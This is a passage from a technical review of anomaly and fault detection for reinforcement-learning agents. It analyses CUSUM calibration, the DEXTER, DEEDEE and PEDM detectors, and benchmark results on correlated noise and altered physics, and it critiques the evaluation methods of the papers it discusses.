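Here $A_i$ is the anomaly score at step $i$. As Aljaafari and colleagues explain, the test accepts the anomalous hypothesis if the ratio crosses an upper boundary, accepts the normal one if it crosses a lower boundary, and otherwise waits for more data. The boundaries depend on the error rates tolerated. With a 1% chance of calling a normal run anomalous and a 5% chance of calling an anomalous run normal, they are about 4.55 and −2.99 on this logarithmic scale.

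For the worn bearing, each score adds $12.5\,(A_i - 0.51)$ to the total, where 0.51 is the midpoint between the two means. If the bearing is worn from the start, the test ends after about 33 scores on average. A test with a fixed number of scores and the same error rates needs 64.

Wald's test is a poor fit for a running agent, because it assumes that one hypothesis holds from the first score. If the bearing wears out at step 100, the test has usually declared the run normal long before that. E. S. Page's cumulative sum, or CUSUM, from 1954, solves this by never accepting the normal hypothesis. Whenever the total falls below zero, it starts again from zero. DEXTER+C, the version of DEXTER with an alarm rule, uses a simple form of it:

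$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + A_t - \bar A)$$

$\bar A$ is the average score in normal runs, and the alarm goes off when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold. Here are ten invented scores with $\bar A = 0.50$ and an onset at step 6:

| Step | Score | Score minus 0.50 | Sum without reset | Sum with reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.49 | −0.01 | 0 | 0.02 |
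| 4 | 0.46 | −0.04 | −0.04 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 7 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 9 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

With a threshold of 0.10 (a realistic one would be much higher), the sum with reset raises the alarm at step 8. The sum without reset raises it one step later because the low scores before onset reduced the sum. After a long normal stretch, that deficit could be much larger. No single score in this example is close to 0.656.

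### What DEXTER+C gives up by having no slack

Nasvytis and colleagues describe their alarm rule as information-theoretically optimal, but the classical optimality results don't apply to it. Those results assume independent observations and a sum of log-likelihood ratios, as in Wald's test. DEXTER's scores are not likelihood ratios, and successive windows share nine of their ten readings.

There is also a practical difference. Wald's test subtracts 0.51 from each score in the example, while DEXTER+C subtracts only the normal mean of 0.50. The form that Mittag and colleagues give for CUSUM subtracts an additional slack $k$:

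$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + e_t - \nu - k)$$

where $e_t$ is the monitored quantity and $\nu$ its normal mean. With slack, the sum tends to fall back to zero in normal runs. Without it, the sum wanders further the longer the episode lasts, and the threshold has to grow with the square root of the episode's length.

Neither paper works out the cost, but a standard approximation, which treats the sum as a continuous random walk, gives a rough idea. Suppose that the worn bearing raises the mean from 0.50 to 0.52 while the sum is at zero, and that the threshold allows false alarms in 1% of normal episodes:

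| Length of normal episodes | Delay without slack | Delay with a slack of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 steps | About 80 steps | About 55 steps |
| 2,000 steps | About 250 steps | About 75 steps |

But the best slack is half the expected rise in the score, so choosing it requires a guess about the anomaly. A lasting rise smaller than the slack may never accumulate. Omitting the slack keeps DEXTER+C closer to being anomaly-agnostic. The harm is moderate in episodes of about 200 steps, but omitting it would be a bad choice for a machine that runs all day.

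A cumulative sum also magnifies harmless differences between episodes. If a normal episode has an average score of 0.51 because its starting position is slightly unusual, the sum without slack reaches about 2 by step 200, which is above the threshold of about 1.6 that gives the 80-step delay. If such episodes are common in the held-out data, calibration will raise the threshold and delay every alarm. This may partly explain why adding up PEDM's scores worked so badly on Reacher, where the target is in a different place each episode.

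Adding a second sum with the signs reversed lets Page's method detect scores that fall after onset, but it also causes more false alarms unless the threshold is raised.

### How DEXTER+C sets its threshold

The calibration uses only held-out normal episodes:

1. Divide the episodes into two halves.
2. Average the scores in the first half to get $\bar A$.
3. For each episode in the second half, add up $A_t - \bar A$ step by step and record the highest sum.
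4. Set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these highest sums, so that about 1% of normal episodes exceed it.

Taking one number from each episode is a sensible way to handle dependent scores. If high scores come in clusters, the clusters raise the recorded sums and therefore the threshold, so the designer doesn't need to model the dependence.

The drawback is that a 200-step episode counts as one data point. Suppose $n$ episodes are available for step 3 and the threshold is their highest sum. If a new normal episode is interchangeable with the recorded ones, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the $n+1$, so it exceeds the threshold with probability $1/(n+1)$. A 1% false-alarm rate therefore requires at least 99 episodes in the second half, or 198 held-out episodes in total.

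Even this is only an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 episodes, there is a 14% chance that the true false-positive rate is above 2%. To be 95% sure that the rate is at most 1%, one needs 299 episodes in the second half, with the threshold set at their highest sum.

Nasvytis and colleagues don't report how many episodes they held out. In similar experiments, Aljaafari and colleagues trained each detector on 45 episodes. If a designer held out another 45 and used 22 of them to set the threshold, the expected false-positive rate would be at least 1 in 23, or 4.3%, even if the target rate were lower. Common percentile functions raise this rate slightly because they interpolate between the two highest scores.

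### The reset missing from the calibration

There is a mismatch in the published algorithm. At test time, the sum goes back to zero whenever it would become negative. In the calibration loop, it does not. Let $P_t$ be the sum without reset, starting from $P_0 = 0$. The two sums are related by

$$S_t = P_t - \min_{0 \le s \le t} P_s$$

The minimum is never above zero, so $S_t$ is never smaller than $P_t$. In the example with ten scores, the lowest value of the plain sum is −0.04, and the final sums are 0.17 without the reset and 0.21 with it. A threshold based on the plain sums is therefore either too low or exactly right, so the false-positive rate can exceed its target.

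If scores have no trend within an episode, the plain sum behaves like a random walk over many steps. By a theorem of Paul Lévy's, the reset sum behaves like a random walk's distance from zero. The reset sum is twice as likely to exceed a high threshold, because a walk can stray that far from zero in either direction, while the plain sum exceeds the threshold only by straying upwards. A target of 1% therefore gives a rate of about 2%. Correcting the mistake would raise the threshold by about 9% and lengthen the delay after a lasting shift by roughly as much.

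A trend can make the error far worse. Suppose that scores in normal episodes average 0.49 for the first 100 steps and 0.51 for the next 100, with little other variation. The plain sum falls to −1 and then climbs back to about zero, its highest value. The reset sum stays near zero in the first half and then climbs to 1, so nearly every normal episode would raise a false alarm.

Trends like this occur. Mittag and colleagues scored fault-free LunarLander runs and compared the steps from 166 onwards with the earlier ones, as if a fault had begun there. Without a trend, the AUROC should be about 0.5. It was 0.81 for one detector and between 0.64 and 0.68 for five others, including the one that uses window statistics. They did not include DEXTER in this test. If DEXTER's scores fall during normal episodes instead, as two of the tested detectors' scores did, the missing reset matters much less.

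The mismatch may be only a misprint. Nasvytis and colleagues write in the main text that they set the threshold by evaluating CUSUM on held-out data, which would include the reset. The pseudocode is also inconsistent about variable names, setting $S_0$ to zero for each episode but then updating $S$. Whether the error affected the published results depends on what their released code does. Measuring the false-positive rate on fresh normal episodes would also reveal a problem, but the paper reports only AUROC and detection time.

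### What different threshold rules promise

Mittag and colleagues set the threshold for most detectors at a high percentile of the normal scores. A threshold at the 99th percentile is meant to give a false-positive rate of 1% per step. With enough data, dependence between steps does not change this long-run rate, but it does change how many episodes contain a false alarm. If scores are independent, about 87% of normal 200-step episodes contain at least one. If false alarms come in runs of ten steps, there are about 0.2 runs per episode, and only about 18% of normal episodes contain a false alarm.

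Dependence also makes the percentile less reliable. Thirty normal runs of 500 steps contain 15,000 scores, of which 150 lie above the 99th percentile. If all 150 come from three odd landings, those landings determine the threshold, and a different set of runs could give a very different value.

For PEDM, Mittag and colleagues set the alarm threshold at the highest score from held-out normal runs. This method has no explicit target for the false-alarm rate, and the threshold tends to rise with more data. For independent scores from a normal distribution, the highest of 1,000 is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 100,000 is about 4.4 above it.

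But if the threshold is the highest score in $m$ held-out episodes, a new normal episode of the same kind exceeds it with a probability of at most $1/(m+1)$, however strongly the steps within an episode depend on each other. With ten held-out episodes, that is about 9%, while a threshold at the 99th percentile of single scores can produce false alarms in most episodes. PEDM's long delays in this benchmark therefore come partly from its scores and partly from a stricter standard for false alarms.

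Conformal calibration turns this ranking argument into a general rule. With $n$ recorded values and a target rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the value at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ in ascending order. For a 1% target and 99 values, this is the largest value. For 22 values, the formula gives position 23, which does not exist, so no finite threshold can guarantee 1%, even though an ordinary percentile function would still return a number.

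The order of successive steps carries information, so they are not exchangeable. Complete episodes can be exchangeable if each begins with an independent reset and the policy stays the same, so a designer could apply the conformal rule to each episode's highest CUSUM value, with the reset included. DEXTER+C already does something close to this.

A machine that never resets has no separate episodes to rank, so statisticians usually control the average run length, which is the expected number of steps before a false alarm.

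### Detecting a change across many streams

The average run length is the standard constraint in research on changepoint detection, the task of finding when a data stream's distribution changes. Nasvytis and colleagues compared DEXTER with two changepoint methods, both designed to detect a change of mean in some of many streams. With a robot, each sensor's readings would be one stream.

Yudong Chen, Tengyao Wang and Richard Samworth present the first, ocd, in *High-dimensional, multiscale online changepoint detection* (2020). It runs several CUSUMs on every stream, each tuned to a different size of change, which avoids having to choose a single slack. It uses the last time one of these sums was at zero as a guess at when the change began, then adds up each of the other streams' readings since that time and combines the totals into a second statistic. A large change in one stream can raise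 the alarm through that stream's own CUSUM, and small changes in many streams can raise it through the combined statistic.

The other method comes from Chan (2015), in *Optimal sequential detection in multi-stream data*. It transforms the evidence from each stream before adding it up. A basic version of this idea, the mixture likelihood ratio, is

$$\sum_{i} \log\left(1 - p + p\,e^{\ell_i}\right)$$

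where $\ell_i$ is the log-likelihood ratio for stream $i$ and $p$ is the share of streams expected to change. Suppose that one of ten streams has strong evidence of a change, $\ell = 5$, and the other nine have $\ell = -2$. A plain sum gives −13, so the nine normal streams bury the changed one. With $p = 0.1$, the changed stream contributes 2.8 and each of the others only −0.09, for a total of 1.9. DEXTER's plain average over dimensions has no such protection. Chan proved that a modified version of this rule has the shortest possible delay as the number of streams grows, for shifts in the mean of normally distributed data and a fixed average run length.

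*High-dimensional, multiscale online changepoint detection* compares detection delays in simulations where five of 100 streams change. Chan's method took 11.9 steps to detect a large change and ocd took 13.7. When the change was one-eighth that size, Chan's method took 1,889 steps and ocd took 584. Even 584 steps is longer than any episode in the tests of DEXTER.

Both methods did poorly in those tests, especially on Reacher, where nearly all their AUROCs were between 0.51 and 0.53. Nasvytis and colleagues report that the methods usually raised an alarm at one of the earliest steps. They suggest that changes in the mean may be hard to detect in noisy environments with many dimensions, but that would explain missed changes better than early alarms. The early alarms are more likely to occur because the arm starts each episode by moving towards its target, which changes the mean of several readings.

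The settings also made early alarms likely. Nasvytis and colleagues set the average run length in normal data to the average length of an episode. If false alarms arrive at a constant rate, about 63% of normal episodes of that length would contain one, even if the data met every assumption. To match DEXTER+C's target of false alarms in 1% of 200-step episodes, the average run length would have to be about 20,000 steps. The comparison is therefore little evidence of how well changepoint methods could do if properly calibrated on normal runs.

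### Why a test for the mean can miss a change in correlation

Autocorrelated noise is a more basic problem for these methods. If errors have a mean of zero before and after onset, each reading's expected contribution to the sum stays the same, so the sum has no new tendency to rise.

Positive correlation makes the sum vary more. For noise with $\phi = 0.95$ and the same variance at each step, the variance of a long sum is $(1+\phi)/(1-\phi) = 39$ times that of a sum of independent noise. The standard deviation is about six times as large, so the sum may cross its threshold by drifting far enough in one direction. This probably explains why, in the test where the only observation is noise, ocd still had an AUROC of 0.79 for noise correlated with the previous step. Chan's method had 0.64. But if the new correlation is negative, errors tend to cancel, so the sum varies less and an alarm is even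 less likely than in normal runs.

A sequential test can detect the correlation directly if its likelihood ratio includes the previous reading. *Multichannel Sequential Detection* (2016) extends the theory to dependent data and includes a test for the correlation coefficient of a process in which each value depends on the last. For $\phi = 0.95$, the test gains an average of 1.16 units of evidence per step. A CUSUM of this evidence with a threshold of 9.9 has a false-positive rate below 1% in 200-step episodes and should raise the alarm after about nine steps.

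DEXTER+C took about 20 steps in the noise-only test, so if the test used the same $\phi$, not knowing the anomaly roughly doubled the delay. The extra delay is a modest drawback, because a test built for correlation with the previous step could easily miss noise correlated only at every second step. DEXTER+C can detect both kinds of correlation because its CUSUM adds up anomaly scores instead of readings. A change in correlation doesn't change the mean reading, but it raises the mean score if DEXTER's statistics respond to it.

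## Test results under correlated noise, altered actions and altered physics

Nasvytis and colleagues designed three sets of tests to check whether DEXTER can detect a change from independent to autocorrelated noise when nothing else changes. The agent trains with independent noise, so its normal runs are already noisy and a detector cannot succeed just by detecting noise.

### Noise alone, on the readings and on the state

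The simplest set, ARTS (Autoregressive Time Series), has no task, and the agent observes a single number that is pure noise. In ARNO (Autoregressive Noised Observation), the simulator computes the next state as usual and then adds noise to every dimension of the observation, so the anomaly is sensory. In ARNS (Autoregressive Noised State), the simulator adds noise to the state before applying the physics, so the anomaly is semantic.

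Errors persist in ARNS but not in ARNO. If the noise shifts a cart's position one centimetre to the right, ARNO changes only the reading, and the next reading gets its own error. ARNS moves the cart itself, and the next shift starts from the new position. If the policy didn't correct them, ten independent shifts would add up to a displacement with about 3.2 times the spread of a single shift, compared with about 9.2 times for shifts correlated with the previous step at $\phi = 0.95$.

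Nasvytis and colleagues defined their noise levels by how much the noise lowered the agent's reward. They trained agents under independent noise of various sizes and compared them with an agent trained without noise. Light noise lowers the reward by about 1%, medium by about 25% and strong by about 50%. The paper does not list the noise sizes, which may differ a lot between tasks.

ARNO covers CartPole, Reacher and Acrobot, the two-link pendulum, with three noise levels and two kinds of correlation, for a total of 18 tests. ARNS has 12 tests because it leaves out Acrobot, where noise on the state tended to increase the reward and the three levels made no sense. ARTS has no reward and therefore no levels, so it has one test for each kind of correlation. The anomaly starts at a random step, but never in the first or last five steps of an episode.

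### Where DEXTER detects a change in correlation

DEXTER had the highest AUROC of four detectors in both ARTS tests, 17 of the 18 ARNO tests and 11 of the 12 ARNS tests. The other three were PEDM and the two changepoint methods, ocd and Chan's.

In ARTS, DEXTER scored 0.89 for noise correlated with the previous step and 0.83 for noise correlated at every second step. The earlier calculation for $\phi = 0.95$ gives 0.79 and 0.72 for the window mean alone, so DEXTER's other statistics probably help here, even though most of them are useless on ten readings. PEDM scored at chance, for the reasons given earlier.

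The ARNO results are almost as good on two of the three tasks. DEXTER's AUROC averaged 0.88 on both CartPole and Acrobot, compared with 0.57 and 0.53 for PEDM. When the noise on Acrobot was correlated with the previous step, DEXTER's AUROC rose from 0.74 under light noise to 0.96 under medium noise and 0.99 under strong noise. DEXTER+C raised its alarm after 8 to 43 steps on these two tasks, while PEDM took 79 to 199 steps with the same kind of alarm rule, which Nasvytis and colleagues added to it.

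On Reacher, DEXTER detected noise correlated with the previous step better than noise correlated at every second step. For the first kind, it scored 0.91 under medium noise and 0.97 under strong noise, but only 0.67 under light noise, where PEDM scored 0.81. For the second kind, DEXTER scored between 0.60 and 0.63 at all noise strengths, and its average delay before raising an alarm ranged from 72 to 197 steps.

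When the noise acts on the state, DEXTER still does fairly well on CartPole, with AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.88 and delays of 17 to 38 steps. PEDM's AUROCs are only 0.56 to 0.66 in these tests, but in five of the six it raises an alarm after 33 to 53 steps, so adding up weak evidence can also work for a prediction-error detector.

DEXTER's worst results for correlated noise were in ARNS on Reacher. It effectively missed noise correlated with the previous step, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.56 and delays of 194 to 199 steps (a miss counts as about 200). It detected noise correlated at every second step better, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.70 and delays of 61 to 95 steps. The order was reversed in ARNO, and Nasvytis and colleagues don't explain why.

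One possible reason is that the policy may cancel noise correlated with the previous step, making it harder for DEXTER to detect. This noise pushes the arm slowly in one direction, and a policy that observes the arm can correct for a slow push. Noise correlated at every second step is harder to cancel because it jumps back and forth between two slowly changing values. When the noise affects only the readings, the policy's corrections cannot remove it from them.

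### Changes of 1% and changes of up to 100%

Haider and colleagues built the older tests for PEDM. They trained an agent in unaltered conditions and then introduced one of five changes during the episode. In three of these, the simulator multiplies the agent's action by a constant, adds a constant to it or adds random noise to it. The fourth changes the mass of all body parts, and the fifth applies a constant external force to the pole in CartPole and to the forearm in Reacher.

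Minor versions change the original values by 1%, and severe versions by up to 100%. For the external force, the minor version is a weak push and the severe version is a strong one. The minor versions had no effect on the reward in CartPole and reduced it by about 1% in Reacher. Haider and colleagues argue that a detector can't be expected to detect such changes, and that missing them is usually acceptable.

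Nasvytis and colleagues ran DEXTER and PEDM on CartPole and Reacher. The CartPole AUROCs were:

| Change | PEDM, minor | DEXTER, minor | PEDM, severe | DEXTER, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action multiplied | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Noise on the action | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Constant added to the action | 0.82 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Body mass | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| External force | 0.59 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.56 |

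DEXTER led on four of the five minor changes, and PEDM led on all five severe ones. PEDM raised its alarm within three steps of every severe change, while DEXTER+C took between 50 and 69 steps on four of them and missed the external force. In Reacher, DEXTER led on all five minor changes, and PEDM led on every severe change except body mass.

Nasvytis and colleagues attribute this pattern to DEXTER's longer window and suggest combining the two detectors. The window explains why DEXTER cannot raise an alarm within three steps, but little else in the pattern. In a 200-step episode with a random onset, about 100 steps are anomalous on average, and only the first nine windows after onset mix normal and anomalous readings. If DEXTER scored those nine at random and all later windows perfectly, its AUROC would still be above 0.95.

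DEXTER's AUROC on CartPole falls from an average of 0.75 for minor changes to 0.62 for severe ones. The window can't explain this drop either, because it has ten steps in both cases. A change that doubles or removes a force should be easier to detect than a change of 1%, whatever the window length.

Part of the gap between PEDM and DEXTER on severe changes probably arises because only PEDM receives the action. Haider and colleagues found that their CartPole policy compensated even for severe changes and lost only 2% of its reward. The cart therefore stayed in familiar states, and the changes were detectable mainly from the mismatch between action and outcome. That could explain DEXTER's low AUROC on severe changes, but it makes its higher AUROC on minor ones more puzzling.

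### Choosing the direction of the score afterwards

A likely explanation is the two-sided AUROC mentioned earlier, which Nasvytis and colleagues define in their appendix as max(AUROC, 1 − AUROC). With this metric, whether high or low scores count as anomalous depends on each test's labels, which a detector in use doesn't have.

The formula also raises the chance level. If a test contains the equivalent of 100 independent normal scores and 100 independent anomalous ones, a useless detector's AUROC will differ from 0.5 by about 0.03 on average, in either direction. Taking the larger value counts every difference as above 0.5, so the average becomes about 0.53. DEXTER's 0.51 to 0.56 for state noise on Reacher, and most of PEDM's results there, are therefore hard to distinguish from guessing.

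A detector can legitimately react to both high and low scores if it rates each step by its distance from the normal average, a rule the designer fixes before seeing any anomalies. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* tested this on a simplified version of the video game Breakout. Neither the detector's raw signal nor its negative had an AUROC above 0.55, but the distance from the normal average reached 0.922.

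The larger problem is that the two-sided formula gives a high score to a detector that merely tracks elapsed time. The normal steps in these tests come from before onset, so they tend to be earlier in the episode than the anomalous ones. Suppose onset is equally likely at any permitted step of a 200-step episode, and the AUROC pools the steps of all episodes. A detector that outputs only the number of steps since the reset would then have an AUROC of about 0.85. A detector whose score falls steadily with time would have an AUROC of about 0.15, which the formula would also convert to about 0.85.

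Scores that fall over time are plausible on CartPole. Haider and colleagues describe a short opening phase in which the cart moves to a stable position, where it stays for the rest of the episode. Detectors that look for rare states score this phase even higher than the anomalous steps. Haider and colleagues report unflipped results, in which a plain isolation forest has an average AUROC of 0.23 on minor CartPole changes and 0.42 on severe ones. Flipping these gives 0.77 and 0.58, close to DEXTER's 0.75 and 0.62.

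This would explain why DEXTER seems to get worse as the change becomes more severe. Suppose its true AUROC is 0.25 for a change too small to matter, because scores fall after the opening phase, and that a severe change raises the later scores and lifts the true AUROC to 0.38. The reported figure then drops from 0.75 to 0.62, even though the detector has responded to the change. The match with the isolation forest doesn't prove that this happened, and Nasvytis and colleagues don't publish the unflipped values needed to check.

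DEXTER+C's delays on minor changes are also suspicious. They lie between 42 and 54 steps in all ten tests, regardless of the change or task. Since a miss counts as a delay of about 200 steps, the alarm must have gone off in roughly three-quarters or more of the episodes in each test. It is hard to see how DEXTER could so reliably detect a 1% change that had almost no effect on the reward. The false-positive rate per episode on fresh normal runs would show whether these were false alarms, but the paper does not report it.

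The ACTI paper later retested DEXTER, taking normal steps from fault-free runs at the same time steps, and got different results. Across six tasks and four faults, DEXTER's AUROC rose with severity, from 0.780 at the weakest level to 0.962 at the strongest. PEDM was ahead at the weakest level too, with 0.827, which contradicts the idea that DEXTER is the better choice for slight changes.

The averages over all levels were closer, at 0.905 for DEXTER, 0.900 for DEXTER+C and 0.917 for PEDM. With thresholds that flagged about 5% of normal steps, DEXTER took an average of 46 steps to raise an alarm and PEDM took 12.5. DEXTER+C took 132 steps, but its threshold was based on whole episodes and was stricter.

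The retest also contains evidence that time alone does not explain the results. When part of each fault-free episode was labelled as anomalous, DEXTER's scores did not differ significantly between that part and the rest. But the six tasks did not include CartPole or Reacher. The episodes were also longer, at 500 or 1,000 steps, and the faults always began a third of the way through, so a short opening phase made up a much smaller share of the normal steps.

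This problem affects the correlated-noise results less. ARTS has no task and therefore no opening phase, so DEXTER's 0.89 and 0.83 there must come from the noise. On Acrobot, four of the six AUROCs are above 0.90, which is more than time alone could produce. Results between 0.6 and 0.85 on the other tasks are harder to interpret, because the time in the episode could account for part of the apparent detection.

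The changepoint methods averaged between 0.72 and 0.73 on CartPole and Acrobot in ARNO, slightly below what a method could get without using any data. If the score is 0 before the alarm and 1 afterwards, a method that always raises its alarm halfway through the episode would get about 0.75. One that always raises it at step 3 of 200 would get about 0.51, much like the changepoint results on Reacher.

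### A high AUROC without an alarm

Two-sided reporting can give a high AUROC to a detector whose scores fall when something breaks, even though its alarm responds only to high scores. This may have happened to PEDM on CartPole when a small constant was added to the action. PEDM's AUROC there was 0.82, its best on a minor change, but its average delay was 200.0 steps, which means the alarm never went off. The true AUROC may have been 0.18.

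The original PEDM results support this. Haider and colleagues reported an unflipped average of 0.55 for the five minor changes on CartPole. The later paper's five values average 0.65 as printed, but 0.52 if 0.82 is really 0.18. The comparison is only suggestive because the two papers used separately trained agents.

Reversed scores probably don't explain why PEDM failed to raise alarms for severe Reacher changes. Its AUROC was 0.95 for multiplied actions, 0.98 for a constant added to the action and 0.98 for an external force, but the average detection delays were 197, 192 and 201 steps. If these AUROCs had been flipped from 0.05, 0.02 and 0.02, the unflipped average over all five severe changes would be about 0.33. Haider and colleagues found an unflipped average of 0.90, so PEDM's scores almost certainly rise when these faults begin.

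The more likely cause is the threshold of the cumulative alarm, which harmless differences between normal episodes can push very high, as discussed earlier for CUSUM. PEDM did raise an alarm for noise on the action, where its AUROC was 0.99, but only after 53 steps. With a suitable threshold on individual scores, it might have detected all four changes within a few steps.

### Does DEEDEE improve on DEXTER?

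Aljaafari and colleagues tested DEEDEE, the version with two features, on the ARNO and ARNS tests for CartPole and Reacher. Its average AUROC was 0.86 on ARNO, about 5 points higher than DEXTER's, and 0.79 on ARNS, about 9 points higher than DEXTER's.

Almost all of the gain comes from Reacher:

| Test | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|
| Noise on the readings, CartPole | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Noise on the readings, Reacher | 0.73 | 0.81 |
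| Noise on the state, CartPole | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Noise on the state, Reacher | 0.60 | 0.77 |

DEEDEE's biggest gain over DEXTER is for medium state noise correlated with the previous step, where it scored 0.87 to DEXTER's 0.51. If both figures are right, the noise changed the level or spread of short windows, and DEXTER failed to use that information. This fits the suspicion that DEXTER's many other statistics mask the useful ones. But DEXTER did better on strong noise in Reacher's readings, also correlated with the previous step, scoring 0.97 to DEEDEE's 0.82.

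Aljaafari and colleagues ran the older tests of altered actions and physics on Reacher and Pusher, where DEEDEE averaged 0.76, slightly worse than DEXTER's 0.79. They did not test DEEDEE on the CartPole versions, where PEDM did best.

Some of the paper's claims do not match its results. It states that DEEDEE beats PEDM in all 12 ARNO tests, but PEDM scores higher on Reacher with strong noise correlated with the previous step (0.87 against 0.82). The paper also counts seven wins over DEXTER in ARNO, but its table shows six wins and a tie.

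The baseline figures probably contain a copying error. Aljaafari and colleagues give DEXTER's AUROC for changes in Reacher's body mass as 0.85 and 0.88, while Nasvytis and colleagues reported 0.71 and 0.73. The other eight DEXTER values for Reacher are identical in both papers, and 0.85 and 0.88 are DEXTER's values for body mass on Pusher. With the original values, DEEDEE's average deficit on the older tests shrinks from 2.8 points to 1.4.

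All the ARNO and ARNS figures for DEXTER, PEDM and the changepoint methods also match the earlier paper exactly. Aljaafari and colleagues evidently reused them, so their comparison does not independently confirm that DEXTER detects correlated noise. The later retest doesn't confirm this either, because none of its four faults was a change in correlation. Differences of one or two points between DEXTER and DEEDEE may come from different random episodes.

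Like the 100 episodes used to tune DEEDEE, the 45 training episodes may have contained anomalies. The paper states that every episode contains an anomaly from a random step onwards, and then that the training episodes come from "this procedure". This may just be loose wording, but taken literally it means that the detectors trained on anomalous data.

The older tests on Pusher may be weak evidence about either detector. DEXTER scored exactly 0.85 in seven of the ten tests, and DEEDEE scored between 0.83 and 0.85 in nine. The severity of the change made almost no difference. By the calculation above, a detector that used only the time since the reset would score about 0.86 in episodes of 100 to 150 steps, and Haider and colleagues describe the same kind of opening phase for Pusher as for CartPole. The similarity between these scores could be a coincidence, but a detector that responded to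 the faults should do better on a severe change than on a change of 1%.

### Results by type of anomaly

The table shows the average AUROC for each group of tests. For PEDM and DEXTER, the AUROC is followed by the average delay of their cumulative alarms, with a miss counted as about 200 steps. Aljaafari and colleagues report no delays for DEEDEE, and a dash marks each group for which they give no DEEDEE results. The AUROCs for PEDM and DEXTER are two-sided, except possibly in the Pusher tests by Aljaafari and colleagues, who do not specify their method.

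| Anomaly | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise alone, correlated with the previous step | 0.51, 200 steps | 0.89, 20 steps | – |
| Noise alone, correlated at every second step | 0.50, 200 steps | 0.83, 28 steps | – |
| Correlated noise on the readings, CartPole | 0.57, 146 steps | 0.88, 17 steps | 0.90 |
| Correlated noise on the readings, Acrobot | 0.53, 165 steps | 0.88, 20 steps | – |
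| Noise on the readings correlated with the previous step, Reacher | 0.84, 20 steps | 0.85, 31 steps | 0.84 |
| Noise on the readings correlated at every second step, Reacher | 0.50, 198 steps | 0.61, 127 steps | 0.78 |
| Correlated noise on the state, CartPole | 0.62, 58 steps | 0.79, 26 steps | 0.81 |
| Noise on the state correlated with the previous step, Reacher | 0.53, 195 steps | 0.54, 197 steps | 0.78 |
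| Noise on the state correlated at every second step, Reacher | 0.52, 199 steps | 0.66, 74 steps | 0.77 |
| Minor changes to actions and physics, CartPole | 0.65, 142 steps | 0.75, 45 steps | – |
| Severe changes to actions and physics, CartPole | 0.96, 2 steps | 0.62, 85 steps | – |
| Minor changes to actions and physics, Reacher | 0.64, 200 steps | 0.73, 50 steps | 0.69 |
| Severe changes to actions and physics, Reacher | 0.89, 169 steps | 0.68, 71 steps | 0.68 |
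| Minor and severe changes to actions and physics, Pusher | 0.74, no delay reported | 0.84, no delay reported | 0.84 |

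## Test results across nine kinds of fault, and what combining detectors would cost

OOD-RL-Bench, which Mittag and colleagues released in July 2026, covers a wider range of faults than the tests of DEXTER, but on only one task, LunarLander. It runs eight detectors against nine faults. At each step, the agent observes eight numbers (the lander's position, velocity, tilt and spin, and whether each leg touches the ground) and fires one of three engines or none.

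The same trained policy flies every run and averages about 230 points, which counts as solving the task. The detectors train on 30 normal runs and are then tested on 20 runs of each fault. Seven of the eight detectors use methods from earlier sections: PEDM, ensemble disagreement, Mahalanobis distance, kernel density, an autoencoder, CUSUM and statistics of recent windows. The eighth, a Lyapunov detector, finds the stretch of flight in the normal runs most similar to the current one and measures how quickly the two trajectories move apart.

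### Edited recordings and live faults

Mittag and colleagues created five of the faults by recording a normal flight and editing the readings from step 166 onwards. They added random noise, set readings to zero at random (dropout), shuffled some sensors' readings in time (broken correlations), moved all readings to a new level with a wider spread (regime switch), or replaced each observation with one from up to ten steps earlier (delay).

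They applied the other four faults during the flight. With a stuck actuator, the engines sometimes repeat an old command instead of following the new one. Scaled dynamics makes every change of state from one step to the next larger than normal by a constant factor, and action-conditioned dynamics does this only when the policy fires the main engine. With gradual drift, the factor grows slowly over 200 steps.

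Editing a recording gives every detector the same faulty data and an original that differs only in the fault. Editing would not work for an engine fault, because the recording would still show the lander responding to the policy's commands.

The drawback is that the policy never reacts to an edited fault, because it chose its actions from the true readings. In a real flight with delayed readings, the policy would correct its tilt too late and might set the lander swinging, which would give detectors more signs of the fault. The delay results come from flights in which the lander flew well, so they may understate how detectable a real delay would be.

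### Comparing scores from the same time step

The fault always begins at step 166, so a detector that only counts steps would get an AUROC of 1 if the normal steps came from the same episode. Mittag and colleagues instead compare each faulty run with a fault-free run that has the same random seed, using only the steps from 166 onwards. The step counter produces the same scores in both runs, so its AUROC is 0.5.

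The Lyapunov detector does little better than chance in this matched-time comparison. Its average AUROC over the nine faults falls from 0.901 within episodes to 0.539 with matched times. PEDM's falls much less, from 0.935 to 0.874.

Mittag and colleagues also report a simpler correction, which subtracts a detector's AUROC on fault-free runs from its AUROC on runs with a fault, then adds 0.5. This can penalise a good detector. If a detector separates a fault perfectly, but its scores drift enough to give an AUROC of 0.68 on fault-free runs, its corrected figure is 1 − 0.68 + 0.5, or 0.82.

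The choice of comparison can also mislead researchers about why a detector works. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up by the same three authors, began with a small within-episode test using one policy per task. In that test, giving the detector the agent's action seemed to raise the AUROC by 0.09. With matched times and ten policies per task, the gain was a ninth as large.

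Two flights compared at the same time step can be in different phases. If a live fault delays touchdown by 50 steps, the faulty lander is still in the air after its fault-free counterpart has landed. A detector may then score the two very differently, even if the faulty flight looks ordinary for a lander in the air. Mittag and colleagues deliberately include such consequences, which is reasonable because the fault caused them. However, a high AUROC on a live fault does not show that the detector responded to the fault itself.

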